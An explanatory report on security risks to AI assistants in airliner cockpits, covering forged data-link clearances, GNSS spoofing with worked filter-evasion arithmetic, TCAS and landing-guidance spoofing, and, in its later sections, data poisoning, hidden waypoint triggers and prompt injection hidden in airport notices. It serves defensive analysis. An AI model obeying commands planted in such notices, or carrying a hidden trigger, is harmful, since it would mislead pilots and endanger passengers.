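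The Department of Transportation accepted all nine recommendations on the FAA's behalf. The FAA acknowledged that growing connections between aircraft and other systems were increasing the risk to air traffic control, data communications and avionics, and the department said the agency was strengthening its risk assessments. This does not show that attackers are already sending false clearances. The US incidents GAO describes in its post, near Newark, Dallas and Denver, all affected satellite navigation.

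### When an assistant handles the clearance

The experiments described so far tested radios, avionics and traffic data. None tested an AI assistant, so its effect on the risk has to be inferred from what it does with each message.

Structured CPDLC instructions are easy for software to read correctly. Free text is harder, and a language model that reads it might follow instructions hidden in it. A transcript of radio speech removes the voice, so "Descend to flight level one nine zero" looks the same on a screen whether it came from a controller, a hoaxer or a cloned voice. A pilot who gets used to reading the transcript may listen less carefully to the radio and miss the clues that make voice harder to fake.

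Readback may also become less useful. When a pilot repeats an instruction, both the pilot and the controller can check it, and the controller will object if nobody in the control room gave it. If the assistant speaks the readback, the controller can still object, but the pilot may not have considered the instruction. An automatic WILCO over CPDLC is worse because it does not repeat the instruction, so the controller cannot check what the aircraft received.

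Many airliners already let a pilot load a route clearance from CPDLC into the FMS, review it and then activate it, which prevents typing errors. If an assistant loaded and activated clearances without approval, the pilot would no longer review them first. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (2022) lists unauthorised CPDLC messages and false data in the FMS as separate threats, but with automatic loading the first could cause the second.

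An assistant could also check clearances better than a person in some respects. Within a second, it could compare each one with the filed route, the terrain, nearby traffic, the aircraft's performance and everything the controller has said so far. It should easily catch an instruction to descend below a mountain ridge or towards another aircraft.

ICAO's altered clearance would be harder to detect. If the aircraft is at flight level 230, with no high ground below and no traffic nearby, a descent to flight level 190 is safe. It is also ordinary, since controllers often have reasons for a descent that the crew can't see. The best clue might be that the pilot had just asked to climb. Checks of this kind can identify dangerous or unusual instructions, but they can miss a false instruction that is neither.

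False alarms limit how strict the checks can be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one clearance in a million is false, and that the software flags 90% of false clearances and 1% of genuine ones. The share of alerts that concern a real attack is

(0.000001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00009,

or about one in 11,000. A pilot who receives 50 clearances per flight would see a false alert roughly every second flight, and could go through a whole career without seeing a true one. Most pilots would learn to dismiss it. An alert like this would be more useful if it came with a quick way to settle the matter, such as a prompt to confirm a CPDLC instruction by voice. Even then, an attacker who controlled both channels could confirm the lie.

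### Authentication and its slow arrival

Better evidence about the sender would relieve the assistant of much of this guesswork. In the simplest form of message authentication, the controller's system and the aircraft share a secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a tag:

tag = *F*(key, message, counter).

The aircraft repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Unlike a checksum, the tag cannot be calculated without the key, so an attacker who changes even one digit of the flight level cannot produce a matching tag. The counter goes up with each message, so the aircraft also rejects a genuine clearance that an attacker has recorded and sent again later.

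Because sharing a separate secret with every control centre in the world would be awkward, many proposals use a public-key infrastructure, in which each sender signs messages with a private key and trusted authorities issue certificates that let others check the signatures. Smailes and colleagues proposed three countermeasures of differing complexity, including this approach and simpler logical checks, and estimated how far each could work without changing the underlying protocol. However, public keys require countries to trust one another's certificates, and an expired certificate could cause an aircraft to reject a genuine instruction to turn away from traffic. The assistant should probably show a message that has an expired certificate with a warning, as it should with conflicting reports about a runway.

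Two larger projects would build security into the network. ATN/IPS, the aviation version of the internet protocol suite, would replace older networks and use the internet's standard methods for authentication and encryption. LDACS, a digital air-to-ground radio, would carry more data than today's VHF links. Its design includes mutual authentication, in which the aircraft and the ground station each prove their identity to the other.

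A secure radio protects a message between the ground station and the aircraft. If someone has already altered a clearance inside the ground network, as in ICAO's example, the radio will still deliver the false version. A signature that the controller's workstation adds and the aircraft checks would protect the message all the way from the workstation to the aircraft, though it would not help if the attacker controlled the workstation.

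Progress has been slow. ARINC 823, an industry standard from 2007, describes how to secure ACARS messages, but few airlines have adopted it. LDACS has been tested in flight, but neither it nor ATN/IPS appears to be in routine airline use. Research continues in projects such as the EU's SEC-AIRSPACE. CORDIS's *Cyber SECurity Risk Assessment in virtualized AIRSPACE scenarios* lists the project's publications, which include a security framework for CPDLC and a method for handing aircraft securely from one ground station to the next. In the United States, GAO was still urging the FAA in September 2026 to develop and carry out a plan for authenticating the text systems.

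The weakness will persist after the new equipment arrives, because airliners often fly for 25 years or more and control centres will have to keep serving older aircraft that can't authenticate messages. New aircraft will also have to deal with control centres that haven't upgraded. If a flight passes through five centres, and each has an independent 80% chance of having upgraded, the chance that all five can sign their messages is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. On the other two-thirds of such flights, the aircraft would have to accept unsigned instructions from at least one centre.

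An attacker could block the secure channel and wait for the crew to use an older one. NVD's *CVE-2025-71410 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes how an attack that ends CPDLC sessions forces crews back to voice, which today has no authentication. An assistant could make the change of channel obvious to the pilot and stop automatically loading clearances until the secure link returned.

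## False position, traffic, landing and camera signals

Aircraft computers constantly use signals from satellites, other aircraft, landing aids and, increasingly, cameras. False signals can therefore affect these computers directly, whereas a forged clearance has no effect until a pilot or a computer accepts it as an instruction. Like ACARS and CPDLC messages, the radio signals generally carry no proof of who sent them.

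### How a receiver finds its position

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, work by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The receiver measures how long the code took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes that distance by about 300 metres.

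The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough for this, so the receiver treats its clock error as another unknown. For each satellite,

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error.

A satellite navigation receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Because it calculates position and time together, false signals can corrupt both.

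GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and their signals arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and other specialists, describes a common pattern. A transmitter jams the real signals, and when the receiver searches for them again, it finds imitations. The receiver then calculates a false position, altitude, speed or date.

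Receivers have a built-in check, called RAIM, which recalculates the position several times and leaves out a different satellite each time. If one satellite is faulty, the others agree much better without it. RAIM is designed for faulty satellites and cannot detect a spoofer that imitates every satellite, because the false signals agree with one another.

A receiver can also seem to recover from spoofing while it still holds false data. It stores each satellite's orbit data until newer data replace them, and a spoofer may have supplied false orbits with future dates. Some of those satellites may still be below the horizon when the aircraft leaves the area, so the position looks correct. When they rise an hour or more later, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits and calculates a wrong position. OPSGROUP thought this could explain the jagged track of a United flight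 from Delhi to Newark in August 2024, which had encountered spoofing early in the journey. Only a full reset of the receiver reliably removes the false data.

### How a false position spreads

Aircraft makers have built GPS into at least 16 important systems, and crews generally cannot isolate the receiver from the rest. A false GPS position can most obviously affect the flight path through the flight management system (FMS). Recent versions use whichever position source reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can still report high accuracy. The aircraft may then drift or turn off its route without an obvious warning.

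A false position may also cause the FMS to reject accurate signals. The FMS can calculate the aircraft's position from ground radio beacons, whose locations it keeps in a database. If it already has the wrong position, it rejects the beacons that are actually nearby as too distant.

Inertial reference systems measure acceleration and rotation, and add up the results to track the aircraft's movement. A self-contained system uses no outside signals in flight, so spoofing cannot affect it, although its calculated position slowly drifts. Many systems from about 2010 onwards correct this drift with GPS, so spoofed GPS signals can make their position false. These hybrid systems also calculate a separate position from inertial data alone.

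The table shows other effects that the workgroup described.

| System | Effect of false GNSS data | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Map display | The map shifts; some crews nearly landed on the wrong parallel runway | The view outside and ground-based landing aids |
| Clock and data link | A wrong date or time can make the ground system reject CPDLC messages | Voice radio, and CPDLC on an older network that tolerates wrong times |
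| Terrain warning | False alerts, sometimes long after the aircraft has left the area | Basic warnings from the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground |
| Position broadcast (ADS-B) | Controllers and other aircraft receive a false position | Radar |

The workgroup worried most about the effect on terrain warnings. The enhanced warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the ground ahead. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes a Boeing 777 over Pakistan whose crew heard "pull up!" at 32,000 feet, far above any mountain. Crews who hear many such warnings may respond more slowly to a real one. Some pilots believed they could prevent false warnings by deselecting GPS in the FMS, but the terrain system has its own connection to the GPS receiver.

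One air traffic control centre told OPSGROUP that its controllers filed 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing from January to July 2024. In 382 cases, they had to give an aircraft headings because it could no longer navigate by itself. They also recorded 36 terrain alerts and eight climbs that nobody had coordinated with them.

### Why a slow drift can escape detection

Navigation computers usually combine their sources with a filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The difference between the measured and predicted positions is *ν*. Both contain errors, so the filter also calculates *S*, the variance it expects the difference to have. It rejects the measurement if

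*ν*² ÷ *S* > threshold.

With one coordinate and a threshold of 9, the filter rejects differences of more than three standard deviations. Ordinary random errors would exceed that about once in 370 measurements.

Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 30 metres and the GNSS position by 40 metres. If the errors are independent, *S* is 30² + 40² = 2,500. A spoofer that suddenly shifts the position by 1,000 metres produces a score of 1,000² ÷ 2,500 = 400, and the filter rejects the measurement.

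Now let the spoofer move the false position by only 2 metres every second. After each measurement, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction *K* of the difference. In this example,

*K* = 30² ÷ 2,500 = 0.36.

The estimate soon follows the false signal with a steady lag, at which each correction equals the drift. At that point 0.36 × *ν* = 2, so *ν* is about 5.6 metres and the score is about 0.01. After ten minutes the filter has accepted every measurement, and the false position is 1,200 metres from the true one, which is further than the jump.

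Spoofing is less effective against a filter that relies more on its inertial sensors. With the same GNSS error and a *K* of 0.01, the fastest steady drift that the filter fails to reject falls from 54 metres per second to about 1.2 metres per second. Even at that rate, the position error could grow to more than 4 km in an hour.

The remedy is to compare GNSS with a position reference that GNSS has not already corrected. The next table uses invented numbers to show how these references differ. The typical error is 300 metres for an inertial-only position after ten minutes and 150 metres for a position from ground beacons.

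| Reference compared with GNSS | Jump of 1,000 m | Drift of 2 m/s for ten minutes | Drift of 1 m/s for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's own prediction | 400, rejected | 0.01, accepted | 0.003, accepted |
| Inertial-only position | 10.9, rejected | 15.7, rejected | 3.9, accepted |
| Ground beacons | 41.5, rejected | 59.8, rejected | 14.9, rejected |

A very slow drift can go undetected within the inertial system's growing error. The beacons' error does not grow with time, so a steady drift eventually exceeds it.

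Most spoofing that airliners have encountered so far has been much cruder than this. OPSGROUP found that many false positions were fixed at a distant airport, such as Beirut or Simferopol, although some moved in circles or followed realistic paths. A filter with a test like the one above should reject a jump to another country. Such jumps still disrupted many systems, which suggests that some of them accept the receiver's output without a comparable test.

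### How often it happens

Counts of GNSS interference vary widely with the method. An ICAO regional safety report counted 36,253 events (25,756 jamming and 10,497 spoofing) between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. But OPSGROUP published an estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in the month from 15 July to 15 August 2024. That estimate came from researchers who searched aircraft's position broadcasts for signs of spoofing, a method that finds many cases crews don't report.

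IATA, the airlines' trade association, recorded 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in its incident database in 2025 than in 2023 (Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*). It also estimated that aircraft lost GPS 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025 (Rediff's *GPS Interference*). That is about 77 times the rate in ICAO's report, probably mostly because the two organisations counted different things. The FAA gave a worldwide average of 900 spoofing reports a day for June 2025 (FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S.*). In India, airlines have had to report interference since November 2023, and the government counted 1,951 cases in the following two years (GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*).

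Nearly all the spoofing in the 2024 workgroup's data came from military units trying to mislead drones, missiles or ships. The workgroup found no direct attacks on civilian aircraft. Its figures on how often airliners receive false signals therefore don't show how an assistant would cope with an attacker who had studied it.

The threat has grown faster than regulators expected. ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters* (2026) reports that an international conference in 2003 considered spoofing difficult to carry out and thought normal procedures would detect it. In its safety plan for 2026–2028, ICAO now treats GNSS interference as a possible precursor to flying into terrain, mid-air collision and loss of control.

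### The King Air crash in New Mexico

On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air C90 air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing its two pilots and two flight nurses. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the facts gathered so far. The night was clear and moonless. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's briefing had included a notice about it.

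The aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 for the airport at Ruidoso. Eight minutes later, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. A pilot replied that they were correcting it, that the aircraft had lost GPS, and that they would need a heading. The crew asked for a satellite-based approach, then changed the request to one using ground-based guidance because of the GPS loss. Pilots of three other aircraft also reported losing GPS.

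At about 00:05, a supervisor at the control centre asked the military to stop jamming, and within three minutes the aircraft's position broadcasts were arriving at their normal rate again. The crew then reported that they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between the aircraft and the airport. At about 00:10, the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The aircraft began to descend at about the same time and hit the ground five minutes later at an elevation of about 9,950 feet.

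The NTSB will not name a cause until its final report, due in 2027, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026). Other accounts go further than the investigators have. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the NTSB stated that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the crash was apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. The preliminary report establishes that jamming was under way and that a pilot reported losing GPS, but not that either led to the collision. It doesn't mention any terrain warning or say which instruments the crew used during the descent.

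The military jams GPS in this area partly to protect civil aircraft, according to Todd Humphreys, a satellite navigation specialist. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), he explains that some tests at the White Sands range involve spoofing, and that the Army drowns out the spoofed signals around the perimeter so that they do not mislead passing aircraft. He thinks the King Air probably encountered this "cover jamming", but the NTSB has not established that. The practice is based on the assumption that a pilot can handle a missing position more safely than a false one. That is usually reasonable, but the jamming still leaves pilots dependent on their other instruments, sometimes on a dark night near mountains.

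### Aircraft that are not there

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) measures distance without GNSS. It sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and it calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have left:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed.

Two aircraft 6 km apart and closing at 300 metres per second would meet in 20 seconds. At around this point, TCAS can command the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots are normally expected to obey the command even if a controller has told them otherwise, and on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

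Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) showed in *On a Collision Course*, a USENIX Security paper, that an attacker can fake the distance to another aircraft. Security researchers had long doubted this was possible, because a false reply has to arrive within a fraction of a microsecond of the right moment. In a laboratory with real avionics, the team made non-existent aircraft appear on the traffic display and triggered commands to avoid them. They also found a way to switch off the avoidance commands on some equipment.

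CISA published an advisory on both weaknesses in January 2025. It judged that an attacker could exploit them in a laboratory but was unlikely to do so elsewhere, because the attacks require very specific conditions. Newer equipment prevents an outsider from switching off the commands. CISA knew of no fix then for the false aircraft, because that weakness is in the TCAS standard.

False collision warnings have occurred in flight, though apparently by accident. In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that did not exist. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment on frequencies that TCAS uses.

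An assistant might spot a false aircraft by checking it against ADS-B broadcasts, camera images and radio calls. Letting the assistant cancel a TCAS command on that evidence would be dangerous. If the other aircraft is real, a few seconds of hesitation could cause a collision, whereas obeying a false command at cruising altitude usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet up or down. The assistant would be more useful afterwards, when it could tell the pilot and the controller that the warning was suspicious. This matters if false commands keep coming, because each climb or descent could bring the aircraft closer to real traffic.

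### False landing guidance

An instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to the runway in cloud or fog. One transmitter shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and another shows whether it is above or below the correct descent path. Each sends two overlapping patterns, one stronger on either side of the path. The receiver compares them:

deviation = constant × (strength of pattern A − strength of pattern B).

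Equal signal strengths indicate that the aircraft is on the path. An attacker who can change their relative strength can make an aircraft that is off the path appear to be on it.

Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) demonstrated false landing guidance in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*. In the laboratory, they controlled the deviation that aviation-grade receivers displayed. They then tested the complete attack in a flight simulator, using a system that tracked the aircraft's position and continuously adjusted the false guidance. The simulated autopilot followed it and touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres to the side of the intended point. Large runways are typically 45 or 60 metres wide, so an error of 50 metres would put an airliner off the runway. The researchers did not test the complete attack on an aircraft in flight. In good visibility, the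 pilot might also see that the aircraft was not lined up with the runway.

An assistant could make a similar check in fog. An aircraft on a normal 3-degree descent path should be about 157 metres above the touchdown point when it is 3 km away. If false guidance has put it on a 2.5-degree path, it will be at 131 metres. A radio altimeter can easily detect that 26-metre difference over flat ground. But over hills, the assistant also needs the elevation of the ground beneath the aircraft, which it would probably look up using the GNSS position. An attacker who falsified both ILS and GNSS might make the height appear correct.

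### Runways that a camera misreads

A camera-based landing system can find a runway without a radio signal. Its software locates the runway's edges or corners in the image and calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's known dimensions. In its ATTOL project, completed in 2020, Airbus used image recognition for automatic take-offs and landings with an A350. The flights showed that the method could work on a large airliner, but Airbus did not report any attempt to deceive the cameras.

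Image-recognition networks can make mistakes when someone alters an image in a carefully chosen way, even if the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial image. To assess the risk, they often allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount *ε*, then search for the combination of changes that does the most harm.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied a mathematical version of this test to software that draws a box around a runway during an approach. They measured the quality of the box with

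score = area shared by the predicted and correct boxes ÷ total area covered by either.

A perfect box scores 1, and one that misses the runway completely scores 0. The method calculates a lower limit for the score across all permitted image changes. If the limit is high enough, no permitted change can make the software miss the runway in that image. The guarantee does not extend to other images or to larger changes.

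In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher and colleagues used related methods on an image classifier that Airbus was developing for taxiing. They found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This is a security concern because an attacker with access to the image can choose the noise, whereas natural lighting mostly changes brightness and contrast.

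A single misread image may not matter if the next one corrects it. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) therefore searched for sequences of small disturbances, and found some that made a simulated aircraft fail as it steered itself along the ground by camera. As with the slow GNSS drift, each error is small and the aircraft's own response lets the next one add to it.

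These studies altered digital images, which in practice would require access to the camera or its data. An attacker without that access would have to change the scene outside. On roads, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) fooled a sign classifier with stickers on a stop sign, but a landing aircraft is much further away. For a camera 2,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 45-metre runway 3 km away would span about 29 pixels, and a 2-metre object about one. An attacker would probably need something large, such as false lights or markings, and people at the airport might notice it. The attack might become easier as the aircraft gets closer, but the pilot and the other sensors would then have a better view too.

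### When more sensors help

Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, after a crash, an emergency locator transmitter sends a distress signal that contains its GPS position. The satellites that receive the signal can also locate the transmitter from the signal's frequency and time of arrival. In several cases during 2024, spoofing made the position in the message false, and the satellites' own measurements revealed the true one (OPSGROUP).

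The benefit disappears if both sources have absorbed the same false data. Suppose that spoofing adds an error *f* to two positions, which also have small errors of their own, *a* and *b*. The difference between them is

(true position + *f* + *a*) − (true position + *f* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

The false part cancels, so the two agree no matter how large *f* is. An assistant that treats agreement as evidence would become more confident in the wrong answer.

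Voting can make this worse. Suppose spoofing has moved the GNSS position by 1,200 metres. The hybrid inertial system and the FMS have followed it and are wrong by 1,190 and 1,195 metres, while an inertial-only position is wrong by 100 metres. The first three sources agree closely, so a majority vote discards the inertial-only position, which is the most accurate. To avoid this, the assistant's designers have to record where each value came from and count all the values that depend on GNSS as a single vote.

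Checks against other aircraft can also depend on GNSS. Landing traffic might disprove a false runway closure, but it appears through ADS-B, which relies on each aircraft's GNSS receiver. If spoofing covers the whole area, many of those positions may be wrong in the same way. GNSS spoofing does not change the distances TCAS measures, so they provide a partly independent check. However, ADS-B and TCAS replies share a radio frequency, so somebody who can imitate transponders might falsify both. A camera is more independent, unless its software uses GNSS to decide which runway it is looking at. In that case, the software could mistake one parallel runway for the other and guide the aircraft precisely to the wrong one.

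Better receivers would stop some false data before they spread. They could check whether the Doppler shift of each signal, the change in frequency caused by relative motion, matches what the aircraft's speed should produce. Special antennas can suppress signals from suspicious directions, such as the ground. Galileo has started to authenticate its navigation data, which makes false orbit data much harder to pass off as genuine. An attacker might still delay and rebroadcast real signals.

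Receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems are harder to deceive, but OPSGROUP expected attackers to adapt. RNTF's *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) cites a 2018 demonstration in which researchers spoofed all the satellite systems at once. The post also says that new aircraft equipment takes years to approve and install, and argues that regulators give too little weight to the risk of waiting. RNTF is a US group that campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has an interest in this argument, but Humphreys makes a similar criticism, saying that the technology in certified receivers is more than a decade old.

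Until better equipment arrives, an assistant could at least keep a record of where the aircraft has been. If the aircraft has passed through spoofing, the assistant could treat GNSS as doubtful until someone has fully reset the receiver, even when the position looks normal again. Inertial systems can then take over navigation for a while, but their errors grow unless ground beacons correct them. Aviation authorities have been retiring these beacons as satellite navigation has taken over. CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, has published guidance on keeping a minimum network of them, and ICAO reports that officials in Asia and the Pacific are considering a similar network for their region.

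## Attacks on the assistant's software, model and updates

An attacker who alters the assistant itself doesn't need to imitate radio signals, because the altered assistant can give wrong advice even when every input is correct. Manufacturers divide an aircraft's networks to keep outsiders away from critical software, but this division is harder to maintain when an assistant needs data from several parts of the aircraft.

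### Three network domains

An airliner typically has three network domains. The control domain is used to fly and navigate the aircraft, the airline information domain handles the airline's business and administrative data, and the passenger domain provides entertainment and internet access. The industry standard, ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network, Part 5, Network Domain Characteristics and Interconnection* (2005), defines each domain by its services, its security and the connections it needs. The domains also have subdivisions. GlobalSpec, for example, describes one part of the control domain for flying the aircraft and another for the cabin environment.

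The Boeing 787's design connected passenger systems to networks that earlier aircraft had isolated, so the FAA wrote extra rules for it. These *Special Conditions* (2008) require the design to prevent all harmful changes to the other two domains from anywhere in the passenger domain. Airbus objected that only complete physical separation could guarantee this, which would rule out even a shared satellite link. The FAA replied that domains could share equipment if unauthorised users had no way to affect the aircraft's systems.

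Another of Airbus's objections is more relevant to an assistant. Airbus said the rules protected the control domain from passengers but not from the airline information domain, which might include pilots' portable tablets. The FAA answered that other rules covered those connections.

An assistant needs data from both of these domains. LeRAAT, for example, combines flight data and warnings with weather and manuals. On a real airliner, the flight data and warnings would come from the control domain, and the weather and manuals would usually come from the airline information domain. Advice about a sick passenger might also require information from the cabin. Cabin systems already face a similar problem. *Assignment Criteria for Function Allocation to Commercial Aviation System Security Domains*, a 2025 paper, describes how digital cabin services increasingly draw on several domains.

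The risk from a compromised assistant depends heavily on which way data can flow. Engineers could put the assistant in the airline information domain and send it flight data over a physically one-way link. A compromised assistant could still mislead the pilot, but it could not send commands to the FMS. An assistant that loads routes or flies diversions needs a path into the control domain, and an attacker who takes over the assistant can use the same path. Moving the assistant into the control domain does not remove the problem, because the weather reports and notices it reads would have to enter that domain too.

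The standard is changing. The US Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) says that a committee was replacing the domains with security zones, which are groups of systems with similar protection needs, with a target date of April 2026. An assistant could have its own zone, with checks on everything that enters or leaves it.

### Tablets, laptops and stored updates

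The passenger cabin is one of many possible routes into an aircraft's systems. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, lists others, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, networks at airport gates, satellite links and software that technicians load onto the aircraft. The final rule had not gone to the White House for approval by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

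The list also includes electronic flight bags (EFBs), the portable devices that have largely replaced paper charts and manuals. DLR's Virtual Co-Pilot is a tablet app, so some assistants may run on an EFB. Shieff's OPSGROUP article *Cybersecurity in Aviation* warns that EFBs could give attackers a way in if operators manage them badly, but it describes no such attack on an aircraft.

An EFB can cause harm even if it has no connection to the aircraft, because pilots act on its results. Many crews use one to calculate take-off speeds. Other things being equal, the speed an aircraft needs to lift off rises with the square root of its weight. If altered software uses 200 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 250 tonnes, then

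calculated speed ÷ correct speed = √(200 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.89.

A correct speed of 160 knots would appear as about 143. Two pilots can each do the calculation on their own tablet and compare the answers, which catches most typing errors but does not help if both tablets run the same altered app. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that people assumed were independent.

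A maintenance laptop may connect to many aircraft, and it connects from inside some of the defences against outsiders. Insiders are also a risk because a technician or a supplier's programmer already has legitimate access.

*Impact of Security Measures on Safety* (2024), a study by consultants for the European regulator EASA, found no specific gaps in the design requirements for aircraft but identified a weakness in how software reaches the aircraft. After a manufacturer releases an update, the update may sit on a server until a technician loads it. If that server is less secure than the manufacturer's own systems, someone could alter the update there.

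Digital signatures can close much of this gap, because the aircraft can check the manufacturer's signature before installing the software. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a draft standard allows manufacturers either to sign the crate, the package in which software often travels, or to rely on signatures on the software parts inside it. A crate's signature protects the parts only until someone unpacks them, whereas a part's own signature can stay with it until it reaches the aircraft. The industry has three signing methods, and the committee was still discussing whether one tool could check them all.

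A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the software since the manufacturer signed it, but it cannot reveal malicious code inserted earlier, for example at a supplier. In such a supply-chain attack, the manufacturer signs the malicious code along with the rest of the update.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in machines and infrastructure, mentions a case in which an update to an email tool for AI agents secretly sent a copy of every message to an attacker. An onboard assistant that depended on outside components for weather or maps could have a similar weakness.

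### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Reviewers can search conventional code for malicious instructions. A learned model is much harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions or billions of numbers that do not form a readable list of rules. The table shows five ways to attack such a model.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Possible effect in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
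| Data poisoning | Before or during training | The model learns to favour an unsuitable diversion airport |
| Hidden trigger | During training, or by replacing the model later | The model behaves normally until a chosen input appears |
| Crafted input | In use | The software misreads a runway image or a spoken instruction |
| Prompt injection | In use | A language model follows a command hidden in a notice |
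| Memory poisoning | In use, with effects that can last | A false note about the aircraft changes the advice on later flights |

**Data poisoning** works because training generally adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all the examples:

average error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example *n*) ÷ *n*.

False examples count as much as genuine ones when a model is trained. Suppose that a model learns from a million past diversions, of which only 20 involved a particular remote airport. An attacker who adds 40 false records about that airport increases the data by only 0.004%, but the false records for that airport then outnumber the genuine ones two to one. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, so an ordinary test would probably miss the problem. For an assistant such as HARVIS, which learned from past flights how to reroute aircraft, the history of the training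 data therefore matters as much as the security of the finished software.

**A hidden trigger**, also called a back door, is harder to find. *BadNets* (Gu et al., 2017) describes a road-sign classifier that was trained to work normally but to read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a particular sticker. In a cockpit, the trigger could be the name of a waypoint. Many waypoints have five-letter names, and there are 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, possible combinations. A test of one million of these, chosen at random, would have only about an 8% chance of including the trigger. Good results on ordinary flights are therefore weak evidence that a model has no trigger. Testers can also look for triggers in other ways, such as by examining the model's internal activity.

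**Crafted inputs** exploit errors the model already makes, without changing the model itself. Besides the altered runway images described earlier, researchers have produced recordings that sound normal to people but that speech-recognition software transcribes as different words. Radio noise would make this attack harder to carry out on a cockpit assistant, though it might also hide the changes to the audio.

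### Commands hidden in text

Language models have an additional weakness. In most current designs, the model converts everything it receives into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and repeatedly calculates

probability of the next token, given (developer's instructions + pilot's question + retrieved documents).

A command in any part of that sequence can influence the answer. In prompt injection, an attacker puts a command into text that the model should treat only as information. For example, a notice about a closed taxiway might also contain an instruction for AI systems to leave a certain airport out of their recommendations. A pilot who read the instruction would find it strange, but the model might follow it and the pilot might see only the resulting list of airports.

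Developers can mark where the retrieved text begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not completely separate commands from data. The markers are part of the model's input, and the model's tendency to follow them comes from training rather than from a rule that the software enforces. A conventional autopilot does enforce such a rule, because its altitude setting accepts only a number, and entering a number cannot change the autopilot's program.

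Imperfect protection matters more against someone who can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of injection attempts, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker with a copy of the model could do most of this trial and error on the ground.

An attacker might target a model like LeRAAT's by forging an ACARS message, altering a stored manual or, if the model also reads NOTAMs, getting misleading text into an official notice. The last method requires no break-in to the aircraft, so a security review that looked only for intruders could miss it. It also does not fit neatly within the FAA's definition of IUEI, which centres on unauthorised access to, or changes to, information or aircraft interfaces, though the definition is broad enough that it might cover a misleading notice.

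A safer design would let the language model extract only a few fixed items from a notice, such as the airport, the runway and the closure times. Conventional software would check these items and handle the remaining processing. A command hidden in the notice would then have little effect, although a false closure time could still pass the checks.

The effect of a successful injection depends on what the assistant is permitted to do. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in general, describes how an error in reasoning becomes an error in action once a model can use tools. It also warns that actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An assistant's permissions therefore need checking as a group.

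### Experiments on cars

Published accounts of the AIR-DA, DARWIN, IPAS and LeRAAT trials do not describe an attack on the assistant's model. The closest experimental evidence comes from road vehicles. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyses a car with two AI agents. One interprets what the driver wants and remembers preferences, and the other proposes how to drive. A separate safety check with fixed rules then tests each proposal against limits such as safe distances and acceleration.

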